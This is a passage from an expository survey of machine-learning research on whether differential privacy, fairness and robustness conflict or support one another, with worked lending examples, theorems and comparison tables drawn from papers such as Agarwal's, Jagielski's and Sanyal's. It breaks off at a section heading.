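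They then tested five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and census records. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, they used a solver to search for a set of records that a classifier could select while approximately meeting all three conditions. The solver found such a set of at least one size for 29 of the combinations. It found one at every size in Taiwanese loan data, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, but at no size for a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban students.

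The solver, however, could see the true labels, which a classifier has to predict from features. Bell and colleagues say they leave finding such a model to later work. Some of the solver's successes are also poor outcomes. In the diabetes data, 90.1% of women and 44.8% of men had the condition, and the solver succeeded only when it selected 5% to 10% of patients. Since the experiment fixed 30% of each selection as errors, such a selection finds at most about 11% of the people with diabetes, and men and women fare similarly because it misses almost everyone with the condition.

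A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference in risk. If a bank wrongly refuses 2% of good borrowers in group A and 7% in group B, it meets a five-point tolerance, but a good borrower in group B is three and a half times as likely to be refused. Relaxing the fairness requirement also does not always help accuracy much. In the population that Pinzón and colleagues constructed, it barely raised the best possible accuracy.

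### Fairness constraints under differential privacy

Some conflicts come from combining two methods that don't fit together. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each record, so it needs a loss that splits into one term per record. A fairness penalty doesn't split this way, because it depends on approval rates across whole groups. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, designed an algorithm called RaCO-DP to get around this problem. It solves

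$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \ell(\theta) + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\Gamma_j(\theta) - \gamma_j),$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, Γ_j is a gap between groups, γ_j is the largest gap the bank will tolerate, and the weight λ_j grows for as long as the gap exceeds that limit. The limits are margins because exact equality is generally out of reach under differential privacy.

At each step, RaCO-DP draws a random batch and adds up the predicted probabilities of each label within each group. Each record belongs to one group and its probabilities sum to 1, so one record can change these totals by at most 1 altogether, and modest random noise is enough to make them private. The algorithm first uses the noisy totals to estimate group sizes, which lets it split the penalty into one term per record and then clip and add noise as in DP-SGD. It then uses the same totals to estimate the gaps and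 update the weights, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because the totals are already private.

Yaghini and colleagues tested RaCO-DP with simple linear classifiers on census income, credit card and Parkinson's disease data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. At any given gap between groups, it was more accurate than earlier private methods with the same ε, and it sometimes nearly matched training without privacy. On heart disease data, it missed 60% of positive cases and the non-private version missed 58%, both at 87.5% accuracy. On the census data, it ran about a thousand times faster per step than the main competing method. A neural network with 6.4 million parameters, trained with RaCO-DP on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, reached 90% accuracy with a ten-point gap in positive predictions at ε = 1. The non-private network reached 95% accuracy.

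This is good evidence that earlier methods overstated the trade-off in combining privacy with fairness. Yaghini and colleagues suggest that it may be less significant than people had believed. But their best results come from favourable conditions, with many records, few parameters and training that finishes within a few dozen steps. The gap widened for the neural network. The privacy theorem also covers only a single training run, but they chose their settings from 200 trial runs, which can also leak information if they use the same private records.

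One of their tests separates the effect of clipping from that of noise. They turned the noise off and required a classifier on the census data to have no false negatives. It missed more than 60% of positive cases with a clipping threshold of 2 or less but met the requirement with a threshold of 12.5 or more, so clipping alone had caused the failure. But raising the threshold had no drawback only because the noise was off, and every private method has to limit each person's influence somehow.

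A better algorithm can't remove the other limits either. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error under exact parity applies to any algorithm the bank chooses. Small groups also remain harder to serve. If the noise shifts a total by 5, the estimated approval rate moves by 1 percentage point for a group with 500 records in the batch, and by 25 points for a group with 20. Yaghini and colleagues' convergence guarantee also weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

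## The view that the properties share a structure and can support one another

A third group of researchers starts from what privacy, fairness and robustness have in common. Each limits how much a model's behaviour may change when something else changes.

| Property | What changes | What should stay nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One person's record | The probability of each possible trained model |
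| Resistance to poisoning | A fraction of the records | The quality of the trained model |
| Adversarial robustness | One applicant's features, slightly | The decision about that applicant |
| Individual fairness | One applicant, for a similar one | The probability of each decision |
| Demographic parity | The group | The approval rate |

Accuracy does not have this form, because a model becomes more accurate by reacting to anything that helps prediction. A method for meeting one requirement may also meet another if both restrict how the model reacts to the same kind of change. Otherwise, their shared structure may be of little practical use.

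### Similar applicants and similar datasets

Individual fairness is the condition of Dwork and colleagues that similar people receive similar decisions. It allows the bank to decide partly at random, and it needs a distance d(x, y) that measures how much two applicants differ for the purpose of the loan. If M(x) is the bank's random decision about applicant x, then for every pair of applicants and every decision a,

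$$\Pr[M(x) = a] \le e^{d(x,y)}\,\Pr[M(y) = a].$$

Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank refuses the first with probability 20%. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the bank must refuse the second with a probability between 18.1% and 22.1%. For applicants who are far apart, the condition allows almost any difference between the two probabilities.

This is the inequality of pure differential privacy, with applicants in place of datasets. It becomes exactly differential privacy when x and y are datasets, M is the training procedure, and the distance is ε times the number of records that appear in only one of the datasets. Dwork and colleagues also borrow the exponential mechanism from privacy research, which picks an outcome at random and makes distant outcomes exponentially less likely. They prove that the mechanism's average error stays bounded regardless of the number of people when the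 population has a low doubling dimension. Collections of datasets don't have this property, so the bound helps fairness more than privacy.

Differential privacy and the fairness requirement to treat similar people alike share an inequality, and techniques for one carry over to the other, but satisfying one doesn't guarantee the other. A bank could train a model with differential privacy and still give opposite decisions to two nearly identical applicants, because the privacy guarantee covers only changes to the training records. A rule that treats similar applicants alike could still reveal a past borrower's record.

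Someone also has to supply the distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might do so, and they call justifying the availability of a distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. The chosen distance also determines how much approval rates can differ between groups. If two people's approval probabilities may differ by at most the distance between them, and no distance exceeds 1, the largest possible gap in approval rates equals the "Earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to reproduce the other. Suppose creditworthy applicants are at distance 0 from each other and 1 from future defaulters, who are also at distance 0 from each other. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B are creditworthy, 30% of group A must move a distance of 1, so approval rates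 may differ by up to 30 percentage points. Individual fairness therefore guarantees demographic parity only when the Earthmover distance between the groups is zero.

### From a robust median to a private one

Differential privacy and resistance to poisoning are more closely related, because both concern changes to the training records. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for turning an estimator that resists corrupted records into a private one.

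Suppose the bank wants to publish the median income of nine borrowers, who earn 20, 24, 28, 31, 35, 40, 46, 55 and 300 thousand dollars. The median, 35, is one borrower's exact income. The bank can proceed in three steps instead:

1. It lists every figure it might publish, here the whole numbers from 0 to 300.
2. For each candidate, it counts the fewest records, s, that it would have to replace to make that candidate the median.
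3. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to the weight e^(−εs/2).

| Candidates | Records to replace | Weight of each, with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 1 |
| 31–34 and 36–40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 28–30 and 41–46 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 24–27 and 47–55 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 20–23 and 56–300 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0–19 | 5 | 0.08 |

Replacing one borrower's record changes every count by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights, by which the bank divides to get probabilities, also changes by at most that factor. No candidate's probability can therefore change by more than e^ε, which is pure differential privacy. (Hopkins and colleagues compare datasets in which one record is different, instead of added or removed.)

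With nine records, the result is private but useless. The bank would publish a figure above 55 about 69% of the time because the list contains so many of them. With 1,001 borrowers, the same list and ε = 1, the published figure has a more than 99% chance of lying between the 481st and 521st incomes.

The method is accurate because the median is robust. Twenty false records out of 1,001 can barely move the median, so any candidate far from the true median has a high count and a tiny weight. One extreme income can move the mean anywhere, so if the bank used the mean, every candidate would have a count of 0 or 1 and the bank would publish an almost random number. For other robust estimators, the bank can count how many records it would have to change to bring the estimate within a chosen distance of each candidate.

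Hopkins and colleagues apply their recipe to data with many dimensions. To estimate the mean of roughly normal data in d dimensions to within α, their algorithm needs a number of records of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2} + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon} + \frac{d \log R}{\varepsilon},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors and the allowed probability of failure. R is a known limit on how far the mean can be from zero. The first term is the cost of estimating the mean without privacy. With α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the second is only a tenth as large, so privacy adds little unless R is enormous. The same algorithm also tolerates a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted records. But it still needs more records than dimensions, so it offers little comfort for the models with trillions of parameters that El-Mhamdi and colleagues had in mind.

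Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou give another general conversion in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023). They prove that, for tasks with few dimensions, the lowest achievable worst-case errors under robustness and privacy are equivalent, and that data on which robust estimation is hard also make private estimation hard. Their conversion produces an impractically slow algorithm even when the robust estimator is fast. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this problem in some important cases, such as estimating the mean and covariance of normal data. Earlier fast algorithms that were private and robust needed at least about d^3.5 records to learn an arbitrary d-dimensional normal distribution, while theirs needs about d², which is a thousand times fewer when d = 100.

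The reverse conversion follows from the definition of privacy. Changing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose a private estimator with ε = 1 goes badly wrong once in a billion runs on clean data. An attacker who changes ten records can raise this to at most about one run in 45,000. But if the estimator goes wrong in 1% of runs, changing five records pushes the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Hopkins and colleagues note that most earlier fast private estimators lacked the very high success rate required for this argument.

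Robustness alone doesn't guarantee privacy. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that privacy must hold for every dataset, whereas robustness guarantees make sense only under assumptions about how the honest data are distributed. Privacy must also protect ordinary records, while robustness mainly concerns outliers. For example, an estimator could round the median income to the nearest thousand dollars and then replace the last three digits with those of a particular borrower's income. It would resist false records almost as well as the median does but leak part of her income every time. The conversions remove such leaks by adding randomness, which somewhat reduces accuracy or increases computing time.

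These conversions are strong evidence that differential privacy and resistance to poisoning support each other in estimation problems. They apply to poisoned training data, not to altered inputs.

### Noise that certifies a prediction

In 2019, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues used the mathematics of privacy to defend against altered inputs. They treated a single input as if it were a dataset and its features, such as the pixels of an image, as the records. A bank could add random noise to the numbers in an application, run the classifier on many noisy copies and take the most common decision. It would add enough noise that no permitted change to the application could alter the probability of either decision by more than a factor of e^ε.

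Suppose ε = 1 and the classifier approves 90% of the noisy copies. After any permitted change, it refuses at most 10% × e, or about 27%, of the copies, so it still approves most of them. Apart from the small error from using a limited number of copies, this proves that no permitted change can flip the decision about this applicant, which adversarial training does not prove.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter soon replaced the privacy calculation with a sharper one, called randomized smoothing. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most common decision has probability p, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter that decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this length is 0.64. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later put a separate denoising model in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier no longer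 had to be trained on noisy inputs.

The noise doesn't protect past borrowers, because the bank adds it only after training. Adding more noise lets the bank certify predictions against larger input changes, but it also blurs differences between applicants that the classifier needs. Still, the technique provides resistance to altered inputs without adversarial training, which tends to increase leakage.

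### Stability under incompatible changes

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the common form to explain why the properties conflict. They mostly use "robustness" to mean that a model stays accurate when it moves to a new population or place (robustness to distribution shift). They argue that trade-offs arise when the properties require stability under incompatible changes, or when using a correlation improves accuracy but another property requires the model to ignore it. They also argue that data alone generally can't show which correlations a model can safely ignore, so they propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

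Fairness and robustness to distribution shift can support each other in some tasks. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) discusses tasks where the label helps to produce the input, as a disease produces the shadows on an X-ray. In an invented example, a classifier detects the disease in 95% of sick men and 75% of sick women. It detects 91% of cases in a hospital where 80% of the sick are men, but only 79% in one where 80% are women. A classifier that detects 88% of cases in both sexes detects 88% in either hospital, which is three percentage points lower than the first classifier in the first hospital and nine higher in the second. This example assumes that the disease looks the same in both hospitals. If the new hospital's scanner produces different images, the detection rates may fall and may no longer be equal.

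Binkyte and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulated patients, for whom a model predicts readmission within 30 days. In the simulation, age affects readmission both directly and through laboratory results and insurance type. They count only the effect through laboratory results as legitimate. Each hospital's policies also affect readmission, and its equipment adds a measurement artifact to the data that is unrelated to patients' health. To test robustness, they trained on data from two hospitals, where the artifact averaged about 0 and 1.5, and tested on data from a third, where it averaged about 3. They ran five methods, each with five random seeds.

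| Method | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses all available signals | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy intervention | Adds noise to every feature | Much lower accuracy, and an attacker can still infer insurance type |
| Fairness intervention | Drops age and penalizes departures from demographic parity | Strong fairness, lower accuracy and more reliance on the artifact |
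| Partial causal method | Adds four synthetic hospitals and varies insurance type in the training data | Best in the new hospital |
| Causal model | Uses the true graph and keeps only laboratory results and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The causal model came first on four of the five measures, but the comparison favoured it in several ways, most of which Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. It had the true graph, which in practice someone would have to learn or guess. Its perfect explainability score of 1.0 was automatic, because the score measured the share of the variation in its predictions that came from the features it was built on. It was also the only method that received the hospital as a separate feature, while the others had information about it only through the noisy artifact. Dropping predictive features can't raise the best achievable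 accuracy, so this extra information probably explains much of the causal model's lead in accuracy.

The privacy result is even narrower. Binkyte and colleagues define privacy as stability when one person's record changes, but their simulation measures whether an attacker can infer a patient's insurance type. The fairness measure tracks the influence of insurance type too, so ignoring that variable improves both scores. They argue that a practitioner can use the graph to see in advance that one change will serve both goals. This helps when the graph is right, but the simulation doesn't test whether differential privacy and fairness can coexist. They also say that other attacks could change the rankings and would typically favour formal differential privacy. They used a single linear model of the world with one set of coefficients, so they don't claim that the pattern holds elsewhere.

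The graph also doesn't overturn the lower bounds on accuracy under demographic parity. The causal model may still make different predictions for old and young patients, because laboratory results carry some of age's influence. It loses less accuracy because it meets a weaker requirement than parity. Whether that requirement is fair enough depends on which influences people consider legitimate. Binkyte and colleagues accept that people may object to using a real causal influence, and that some tensions, including the one between strong privacy and usefulness, may never fully disappear.

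With real data, researchers often disagree about the causal graph. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the COMPAS records to suggest that heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods may distort predictions of reoffending. Correcting for this could make risk scores both fairer and more accurate, but only if the assumed effect of policing is about right. A wrong arrow in the graph could cause a model to drop a useful signal or keep a discriminatory one.

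*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, warns that methods for learning causal structure from data can be too conservative and lose diagnostic precision. It proposes a penalty that balances predictive value against causal robustness, which manages the trade-off without eliminating it.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) provides the most direct evidence against the causal remedy. It compared models on real tabular data and found that those using all the available features were more accurate than those restricted to causal features, in both the original setting and new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new settings. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that performed no better than the researchers' own selection. These results don't contradict the theory, because the datasets probably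 don't meet its assumptions, and causal methods might still do better on other data. But the paper argues that supporters of causal methods now have to produce real benchmark datasets on which the methods succeed.

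## Can a learning algorithm be both differentially private and fair?

Individual fairness is defined by the same form of inequality as differential privacy, but group conditions such as equal opportunity are not. A classifier that meets a group condition on one population may violate it on a slightly different one, yet a private training procedure has to behave almost identically on both.

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) claimed to prove that no algorithm can combine pure differential privacy, exact equal opportunity and better accuracy than a constant classifier. Their plan was to take a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on one population and construct a neighbouring population on which it doesn't. A purely private algorithm might still output that classifier on the new population, where it would be unfair.

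A year later, Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* reported a gap in the proof. Cummings and colleagues had calculated true positive rates of ¼ − τ and ¼ + τ for the two groups on the new population, where τ is a small shift. But the classifier approves every deserving person in both groups, so both rates are 1 and equal opportunity still holds. The two figures look like shares of the whole population, not of the deserving people in each group. Agarwal could not repair the argument along the same lines, but he proved a stronger theorem a different way.

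### The proof from positive probability

Agarwal proved that an algorithm can output only constant classifiers if it satisfies pure differential privacy for some finite ε and every classifier it outputs is at least approximately fair. The theorem holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, even for a bank that knows its population exactly instead of having a sample. It also applies when a perfectly accurate and fair classifier exists. Pinzón and colleagues' theorem, which covers only equal opportunity, does not apply in that case.

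Suppose the bank's training procedure has some chance, however small, of producing a classifier h from its present records. If replacing one record reduced that chance to zero, pure privacy would require a positive number to be at most e^ε times zero, which is impossible. The same argument applies to each further replacement, so h still has a positive probability when none of the original records remain. Therefore, if the procedure can produce a classifier from one dataset, it can produce it from every dataset. Agarwal treats whole populations as the datasets and moves between them in small steps, but the reasoning is the same.

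The bank has promised that every classifier it might output is fair for the population it serves. Since it might output h whatever the population is, h has to be fair for every population.

Only constant classifiers pass this test. If h is not constant, it refuses some applicant and approves another. If both belong to the same group, any applicant from the other group gets a different answer from one of them, so there is always a pair from different groups whom h treats differently. Say that h refuses people in group A with features x₁ and approves people in group B with features x₂. Agarwal then builds a population from four kinds of people, here with 1% as the small share:

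| Applicants | Share of population | Decision of h |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, features x₁, would repay | 49% | Refuse |
| Group A, features x₁, would default | 1% | Refuse |
| Group B, features x₂, would repay | 1% | Approve |
| Group B, features x₂, would default | 49% | Approve |

On this population, h refuses every good borrower in group A and approves every good borrower in group B. The false positive rates and the overall approval rates also differ by 100 points, so h is unfair under any reasonable tolerance. h would violate demographic parity on the two 49% rows alone, but without the 1% rows group B would have no good borrowers and equal opportunity would be undefined. If h favours group A instead, it is unfair on a similar population.

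The proof is correct, but it relies on probabilities too small to matter to a bank. With 1,000 records and ε = 1, the guaranteed probability of outputting h after replacing every record is only e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Even an unfair output this rare violates the requirement that every output be fair.

The theorem rests on three assumptions: δ is zero, the algorithm must work for every possible population, and every output must be fair. Agarwal suggests relaxing the last two. The proof also fails if δ is positive, because changing one record can then reduce a classifier's probability from as much as δ to zero. Privacy and fairness may still conflict in that case, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

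### Fairness with high probability

Along with their impossibility claim, Cummings and colleagues gave a private learner that is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) presents two such algorithms for equalized odds. Its motivating example is a lender that must not discriminate by race but may not be allowed to collect racial data. A regulator who holds the data could help train the model, and differential privacy would keep the finished model from revealing any one person's race. The guarantee therefore mainly protects group membership, not the rest of the record.

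In the first algorithm, the bank trains an ordinary classifier without the group column. It then counts how often the classifier approves good borrowers and future defaulters in each group, and adds random noise to the counts. From the noisy counts, it calculates how often to overturn the classifier's decisions in each group so that the groups' error rates nearly match, with as few mistakes as possible. The result is private because the algorithm uses group membership only through the noisy counts.

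Suppose there are two groups, and let n_min be the number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as good borrowers in group B. With probability at least 1 − β, the gap between the groups' error rates exceeds the bank's chosen tolerance by at most

$$\frac{8\ln(8/\beta)}{\varepsilon\, n_{\min} - 4\ln(8/\beta)}.$$

With ε = 1 and β = 5%, the excess is at most 0.8 percentage points if n_min is 5,000. If n_min is 100, the limit is 51 points, which is almost no guarantee, and the theorem doesn't apply if n_min is below about 20. Accuracy depends instead on the total number of records. With 100,000 records, the noise added for privacy raises the method's error by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

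Agarwal says his theorem differs from this work because Jagielski and colleagues use approximate privacy. Their second algorithm does, but their first satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0). The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the first algorithm because that algorithm is allowed to be unfair with probability β. The theorem's most important assumption here is therefore that every output must be fair.

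The first algorithm requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which may be illegal. Even without noise, the algorithm may also be less accurate than the best fair classifier. The second algorithm avoids both problems by running a repeated game. In each round, a "learner" picks a classifier and an "auditor" raises the penalty on whichever fairness conditions the classifier violates. Both choices are randomized to protect privacy, and the bank ends up with an average of the classifiers.

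A limit B on the auditor's penalties creates a further trade-off. Raising B reduces the remaining unfairness, which includes a 1/B term, but the bound on the extra error grows in proportion to B. The bank could remove the extra error by playing more rounds if privacy didn't require adding more noise to each round as their number grows. Jagielski and colleagues describe this trade-off as one that appears only when privacy, fairness and accuracy are all required. But their bounds apply to one algorithm, so another might avoid the trade-off. They largely avoid it themselves for equal false positive rates when the classifier may use group membership.

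An algorithm can satisfy even exact equal opportunity and pure differential privacy together if fairness is measured on average over its random choices. Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems*, consider a lender or employer that can accept only a fixed number of applicants. To fill one place, it uses the exponential mechanism, which picks an applicant with probability proportional to e^(εr/2), where r is the applicant's score between 0 and 1. This protects the applicants' data but not the records used to train the scoring model.

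In an invented example, good applicants in group A all score 0.7, while half of those in group B score 0.9 and half score 0.4. When ε is small, group A's good applicants have the better chance of selection because their average score is higher. When ε is large, group B's have the better chance because the selection strongly favours the highest scores. In a large pool, the chances are equal at about ε = 3.3, and the selection still favours high scores. Khalili and colleagues identify sufficient conditions for such a balance and show that it can be more accurate than picking at random. But the ε that balances the groups may give weak privacy, so the lender can't choose it freely.

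### How far private training moves a model

The remaining assumption is that the algorithm must work for every possible population. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) regard the populations in the impossibility proofs as unrealistic. In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, they instead calculate how much privacy can change the fairness of a particular model.

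The proof uses the model's confidence margin, which is the score it gives an applicant's true label minus the highest score it gives any other label. The margin is positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. Private training moves the parameters some distance from where ordinary training would put them, and each applicant's margin changes by at most a constant times that distance. A decision can flip only if this change is at least as large as the margin's absolute value. Privacy can therefore alter a group's error rates only through the members whom the model classifies with little confidence.

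Mangold and colleagues then bound the distance. For a model with P parameters and n training records, the change in a group's fairness is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\frac{\chi\sqrt{P}}{\mu\, n\, \varepsilon},$$

leaving aside logarithms and constants. Here χ is large when many margins are small, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If χ, P and μ stay the same, ten times as many records reduce the possible change about tenfold. The bound covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and differences in accuracy.

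They computed the limit for logistic regression at ε = 1. On about 182,000 records of celebrity photographs, there was a 99% probability that equal opportunity would change by at most 10.4 percentage points. On 1.5 million census records, the limit was 0.17 points. The changes they observed in 100 private models were smaller than these limits and shrank at a similar rate.

The bound is strong evidence against a general conflict, but it applies to simple models. The loss must have a single minimum and curve upwards everywhere around it, which is not true of neural networks. The argument about margins works for any two models, so a similar result for neural networks would need a bound on how far private training moves their parameters. Mangold and colleagues say that finding a tight bound of this kind is challenging. The existing bound also only compares private training with ordinary training,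 so if ordinary training produces an unfair model, private training will probably produce one about as unfair.

### Populations with many rare subgroups

More data may not help if it keeps bringing in new kinds of people. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner sometimes has to memorize individual records to be as accurate as possible. If a bank's dataset has only one beekeeper who works abroad half the year, her record is the bank's only evidence about the next such applicant. A bank that ignores it loses accuracy on her subgroup, and many such subgroups together may make up a noticeable share of the population. Differential privacy limits how much a model can rely on any single record, so it can reduce accuracy on these subgroups.

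*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) uses a similar model of the population to prove a conflict under approximate privacy. A few subgroups are common, while N rare ones together make up a share p of the population. Everyone in a subgroup has the same label, which can't be predicted from the labels of other subgroups. N is proportional to the number of records n, so that N = cn for a fixed c. Each rare subgroup therefore appears p/c times on average, however large the dataset is.

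Their first theorem applies to any algorithm with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subgroups with more than one record. On some populations of this kind, the algorithm's overall error is at most 2.5%, but its error on the rare subgroups is at least 50 percentage points higher.

The proof counts how often each subgroup appears. Let p be 2.5% and c be 10, and suppose there are ten equally likely labels.

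1. In a large dataset, every common subgroup appears many times, so the algorithm makes no mistakes on it. Even if it misclassifies everyone else, its overall error is at most 2.5%.
2. A rare subgroup appears 0.0025 times on average, so almost all of them appear once or not at all.
3. If a subgroup doesn't appear, the algorithm has a 10% chance of guessing its label.
4. If a subgroup appears once, privacy limits how much the label on that record can affect the prediction. The chance of a correct answer is at most 10% × e^1.1 + 1%, or about 31%.
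5. The error on rare subgroups is therefore at least about 69%, which is more than 66 points above the overall error.

The published proof uses larger values of p and treats 10% as an upper limit on the error in rare subgroups. This looks like a slip, because the error on unseen subgroups is at least 90%. The theorem still holds when p is no more than the allowed overall error.

This theorem shows less about privacy than it seems to, because most of the accuracy gap in the example comes from missing records. The data contain no examples from 99.75% of the rare subgroups, so even a non-private algorithm would fail on them.

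A lemma in the same paper shows the effect of privacy alone. Suppose a rare subgroup has five records, two labels are equally likely, and the bank trains with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Changing all five labels changes the probability of any prediction by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a is the average chance of a correct answer, then a ≤ 1.65(1 − a), so the error is at least 38%. A non-private algorithm could learn the label from one record. The general lemma allows a small positive δ and any number of labels, but its minimum error for two equally likely labels is lower, at about 17%.

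Sanyal and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that behaves this way. It flips each recorded label with probability 47.5% and then takes a majority vote within each subgroup, which gives pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1. It mislabels subgroups with more than 6,000 records less than 5% of the time, but a subgroup with five records about 45% of the time.

The effect shrinks quickly as the privacy guarantee weakens. At ε = 1, the same calculation gives a minimum error of 27% for a subgroup with one record and less than 1% for a subgroup with five. Such theorems therefore predict serious harm to small subgroups under strict privacy, and to subgroups with one or two records under moderate privacy. Sanyal and colleagues also prove that extremely strict privacy can narrow the accuracy gap again, because the algorithm then fails on the common subgroups too.

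These results don't contradict Mangold and colleagues, because their bound on the change in fairness shrinks as records are added only if the margins don't shrink too. In the models they study, one record can move the parameters by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of records. If a single record is the only evidence about a subgroup, the model's confidence about that subgroup also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the noise that hides the record. With 100,000 records, ε = 1 and their value of δ, the noise in any one direction is nearly seven times as large as the most one record can move the parameters. Adding records from other subgroups doesn't improve this ratio. The bound is therefore of little use for rare subgroups, but it is useful for a bank comparing two large groups whose members it mostly classifies with confidence.

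Sanyal and colleagues also tested their prediction on real data. They trained a neural network to predict gender from celebrity photographs and used 11 other attributes, such as hair colour, to divide the images into as many as 2,048 subgroups. Subgroups with fewer than 40 test images formed the minority. Stricter privacy widened the gap between minority and overall accuracy. They found the same pattern on CIFAR10 and on records of law students, as long as the models remained accurate overall. At the strictest privacy settings, the models became inaccurate for nearly everyone and the gap narrowed, as the theory predicts.

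In one check, they divided the photographs by a different set of 11 attributes. The subgroups had similar sizes, but privacy did not produce the same large accuracy gap, so size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a subgroup loses. The network may learn about many small subgroups from images of larger ones that resemble them. The theorem rules this out by assuming that labels are unrelated across subgroups. Measurements of DP-SGD on small groups also show that losses depend on more than size.

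### Who pays when one person moves

A theorem from April 2026 shows the effect of the population in an even simpler setting. In *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location*, Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues (2026) study where to build a public facility on a line when people's locations are private. The median location minimizes total travel. They measure unfairness by the largest extra distance anyone must travel because the planner used a private method instead of choosing the median.

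Suppose 101 people live along a 10-kilometre road, 51 at the west end and 50 at the east end. The best place for a library is the west end. If one person moves from west to east, the best place is the east end. Let b be the larger of two probabilities: that a private method builds in the eastern half before the move, and that it builds in the western half after it. Either outcome makes somebody travel at least 5 kilometres further than the best location would. After the move, the method builds in the eastern half with probability at least 1 − b. Privacy allows this probability to be at most e^ε times what it was before the move, so

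$$1 - b \le e^{\varepsilon} b, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad b \ge \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

For ε = 1, every private method has at least a 27% chance of such an outcome on one of the two arrangements. Unlike Agarwal's theorem, this result doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A positive δ hardly changes the bound, which becomes (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

This measure of fairness is debatable, however. A library in the middle of the road would be 5 kilometres from everybody, which many people would consider the fairest choice, but the measure counts it as a loss of 5 kilometres for everyone at the favoured end. The theorem concerns how unevenly the losses from privacy fall on people and does not address how evenly they share the benefits of the library.

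The arrangement is also unusual, because nobody lives near the middle. Fish and colleagues keep the privacy guarantee for all arrangements but require fairness only on more natural ones, where people cluster around the median. For one such family, a private method keeps everyone's extra distance to the order of

$$\frac{m}{n\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta},$$

where m is the length of the road, n the number of people and β the chance of failure. With 10,000 people, ε = 1 and β = 1%, this is about 5 metres, up to a constant factor. No private method can do better by more than a constant factor, and the same method also achieves nearly the lowest possible increase in total travel. In this problem, privacy has a price in both fairness and efficiency, but pursuing both at once adds no further cost on natural arrangements.

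No single theorem yet describes every combination of privacy, fairness and accuracy that an algorithm can achieve. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, calls the unified theory incomplete. The existing results reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues, impossibility claim | Pure privacy; exact equal opportunity in every output | Only trivial accuracy, but the proof has a gap |
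| Agarwal | Pure privacy; any population; every output at least approximately fair | Only constant classifiers |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Privacy mainly for group membership; approximate equalized odds with high probability; large enough groups | Privacy and fairness coexist, with an extra error that shrinks as data grow |
| Khalili and colleagues | A fixed number of places; fairness averaged over random selections; suitable scores | Pure privacy and exact equal opportunity coexist, with better accuracy than random selection |
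| Mangold and colleagues | A loss with a single, well-curved minimum; margins that don't shrink | Privacy changes fairness by at most the order of √P/n |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Approximate privacy; rare subgroups that multiply with the data; unrelated labels | Overall error can be at most 2.5% with an accuracy gap of at least 50 points |
| Fish and colleagues, all arrangements | Pure privacy; people anywhere on a line | At ε = 1, at least a 27% chance on some arrangement that someone travels half the line's length further |
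| Fish and colleagues, natural arrangements | Pure privacy; people clustered around the median | Nearly optimal fairness and total travel together |

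## Why differentially private training costs small groups more

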